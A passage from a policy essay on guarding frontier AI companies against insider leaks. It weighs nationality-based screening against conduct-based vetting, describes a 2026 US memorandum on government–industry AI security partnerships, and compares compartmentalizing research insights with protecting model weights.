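Foreign governments can put pressure on citizens who live abroad, especially through relatives at home. Some companies may therefore be tempted to keep foreign staff away from their most valuable secrets, but nationality would be a crude test. One of the three engineers, Samaneh Ghandali, was an Iranian national who became a US citizen in about 2018, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Indictment* (2026). A citizens-only rule would not have excluded her in 2026, nor would it have excluded Hanssen, Manning or Snowden.

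Screening by birthplace would flag more people, nearly all of them innocent. Much of the AI workforce in the United States comes from abroad. Suppose 600 of a company's 1,000 researchers were born abroad, and assume, without any evidence, that they are twice as likely to leak as their colleagues. If the company could replace all 600 with equally good researchers born in the United States, the yearly chance of a leak would fall from 63 percent to 47 percent.

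If a full leak means losing eight months, that saves 1.3 months, which an 11 percent slowdown would cancel out. A company that gave up 60 percent of its researchers would almost certainly lose more than that, because it could not replace them all with people as good. At lower leak rates, the case for exclusion is even weaker.

Exclusion is also unfair to people who would never have leaked anything, and US law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, with some exceptions for national security. Exclusion could make a company less secure too, because employees who are treated as suspects have less reason to be loyal and may be slower to report that a foreign official has approached them.

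A company can look at conduct instead of nationality and apply the same rules to everyone. Ding's undisclosed work for a Chinese start-up was a warning sign whatever his nationality. Excluding people by nationality is harder to avoid at ISL5, where Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reserve the most sensitive insights for people cleared by one country. A company that keeps few secrets at that level would exclude fewer people.

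### What the US government offers and asks

President Trump signed a memorandum on AI and national security on 5 June 2026. It tells four senior officials, including the Director of National Intelligence, to develop partnerships within 120 days with "willing private-sector companies" that build the most advanced AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) lists what the partnerships may include:

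- sharing intelligence about threats
- joint exercises in which testers attack AI systems
- help with vetting personnel
- joint security research that companies could not do alone
- better physical and digital security for data centres
- technical support like that given to defence contractors

Help with vetting may be the most useful kind of government help for stopping insiders. A company can check references and criminal records, but it cannot find out whether an applicant appears in a foreign intelligence service's messages. But if an agency advised against hiring someone and kept its reasons secret, the company could not judge the evidence and the applicant could not answer it.

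The memorandum's public text does not require AI companies to vet their staff or divide their research. It does require that no company be able to disable an AI system that national security agencies depend on, or to materially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier would also have to stop its own insiders from making such changes, so the requirement addresses tampering more than theft. With some exceptions, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, which may contain further requirements.

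NSPM-11 replaced a Biden administration memorandum. The earlier memorandum told officials to give AI developers timely information about cyber attacks and foreign spying, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Both administrations therefore wanted to help companies defend themselves.

Constantin reports that the Alfozan prosecution is tied to a presidential memorandum on American leadership in superintelligence. This may not be NSPM-11, which is about "Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise" and mentions neither superintelligence nor prosecutions. An executive order of 29 September could explain part of the difference, because it replaced the government's term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

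In early October Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. When the Department of Justice announced Alfozan's arrest, Clayton said the case underscored the force's importance. FBI Director Kash Patel called protecting American AI one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities.

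More investigators may deter some thieves, but the government still leaves most decisions about internal security to the companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance has praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Another executive order from June asked agencies to create a framework for companies to disclose their models, but the framework is voluntary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. So a company that bears only part of the harm from a leak still has a reason to spend too little on preventing one.

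### Who wants stronger walls, and who doubts them?

*Closing the AI Security Gap* calls for protection against leading states' standard operations (RAND's class 4) for any internal model that is riskier than the company's best public one. It argues that the danger is growing quickly, citing a UK government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks double at least every four months. It describes a sudden jump in biological skills as plausible within six to twelve months. Starting with the riskiest internal models would also let companies try out strict security before imposing it on everyone.

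This is good evidence that theft could do more harm, but weaker evidence that compartments are the right remedy. The newsletter's recent examples include a misconfigured publishing system that revealed Anthropic's Mythos Preview model early, and the accidental release of source code for its programming tool, Claude Code. Better checks before publication would have prevented both. The newsletter recognizes that strict security burdens staff, and warns that proposals that ignore this will lead to more inaction.

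The main argument against compartmentalizing ideas is that they will get out anyway. Researchers change jobs, and rivals make the same discoveries, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they separately found weaknesses in cryptography. If rivals would find an idea within two months, a leak shortens the developer's lead by at most two months. With a 5 percent chance of a leak, compartmentalization would then be worthwhile only if it slowed research by less than 1 percent.

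Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that insights leak easily but think practical steps can substantially reduce the risk. Both sides could be right about different secrets. A training trick may spread within weeks, while Google's designs for chips and supercomputers took years of work that a rival could not easily repeat.

Leo Szilard worried about the harm to science, and Senator Moynihan's commission worried about the wider burden of secrecy. Their objections apply most directly to colleagues inside the same organization. Outside scientists lose nothing more when a company divides up secrets it already kept from them, unless stricter rules also stop its researchers from publishing or attending conferences.

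Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think it could also be reasonable for a company to guard its weights strictly and its ideas lightly if it believes adversaries are more likely to target the weights. They decline to judge whether any level of compartmentalization is worth its burdens.

The break-even calculation somewhat supports this option, because strict controls on weights slow fewer people than separating research teams does. Weights also pose the most immediate danger of misuse. However, a rival with enough chips and engineers might gain more from the ideas than from the weights, and this option would protect the ideas only lightly.

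Protecting insights more strictly than weights would make little sense, because someone who has the weights can work out some of the techniques behind them. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat protection of the weights as a foundation for protecting insights. They also advise companies that might later need ISL4 or ISL5 to start planning the slowest parts now, such as secure buildings and personnel checks. A company can do much of that planning without slowing its research, and it would then have less to build if leaks proved more common or more harmful than it had assumed.
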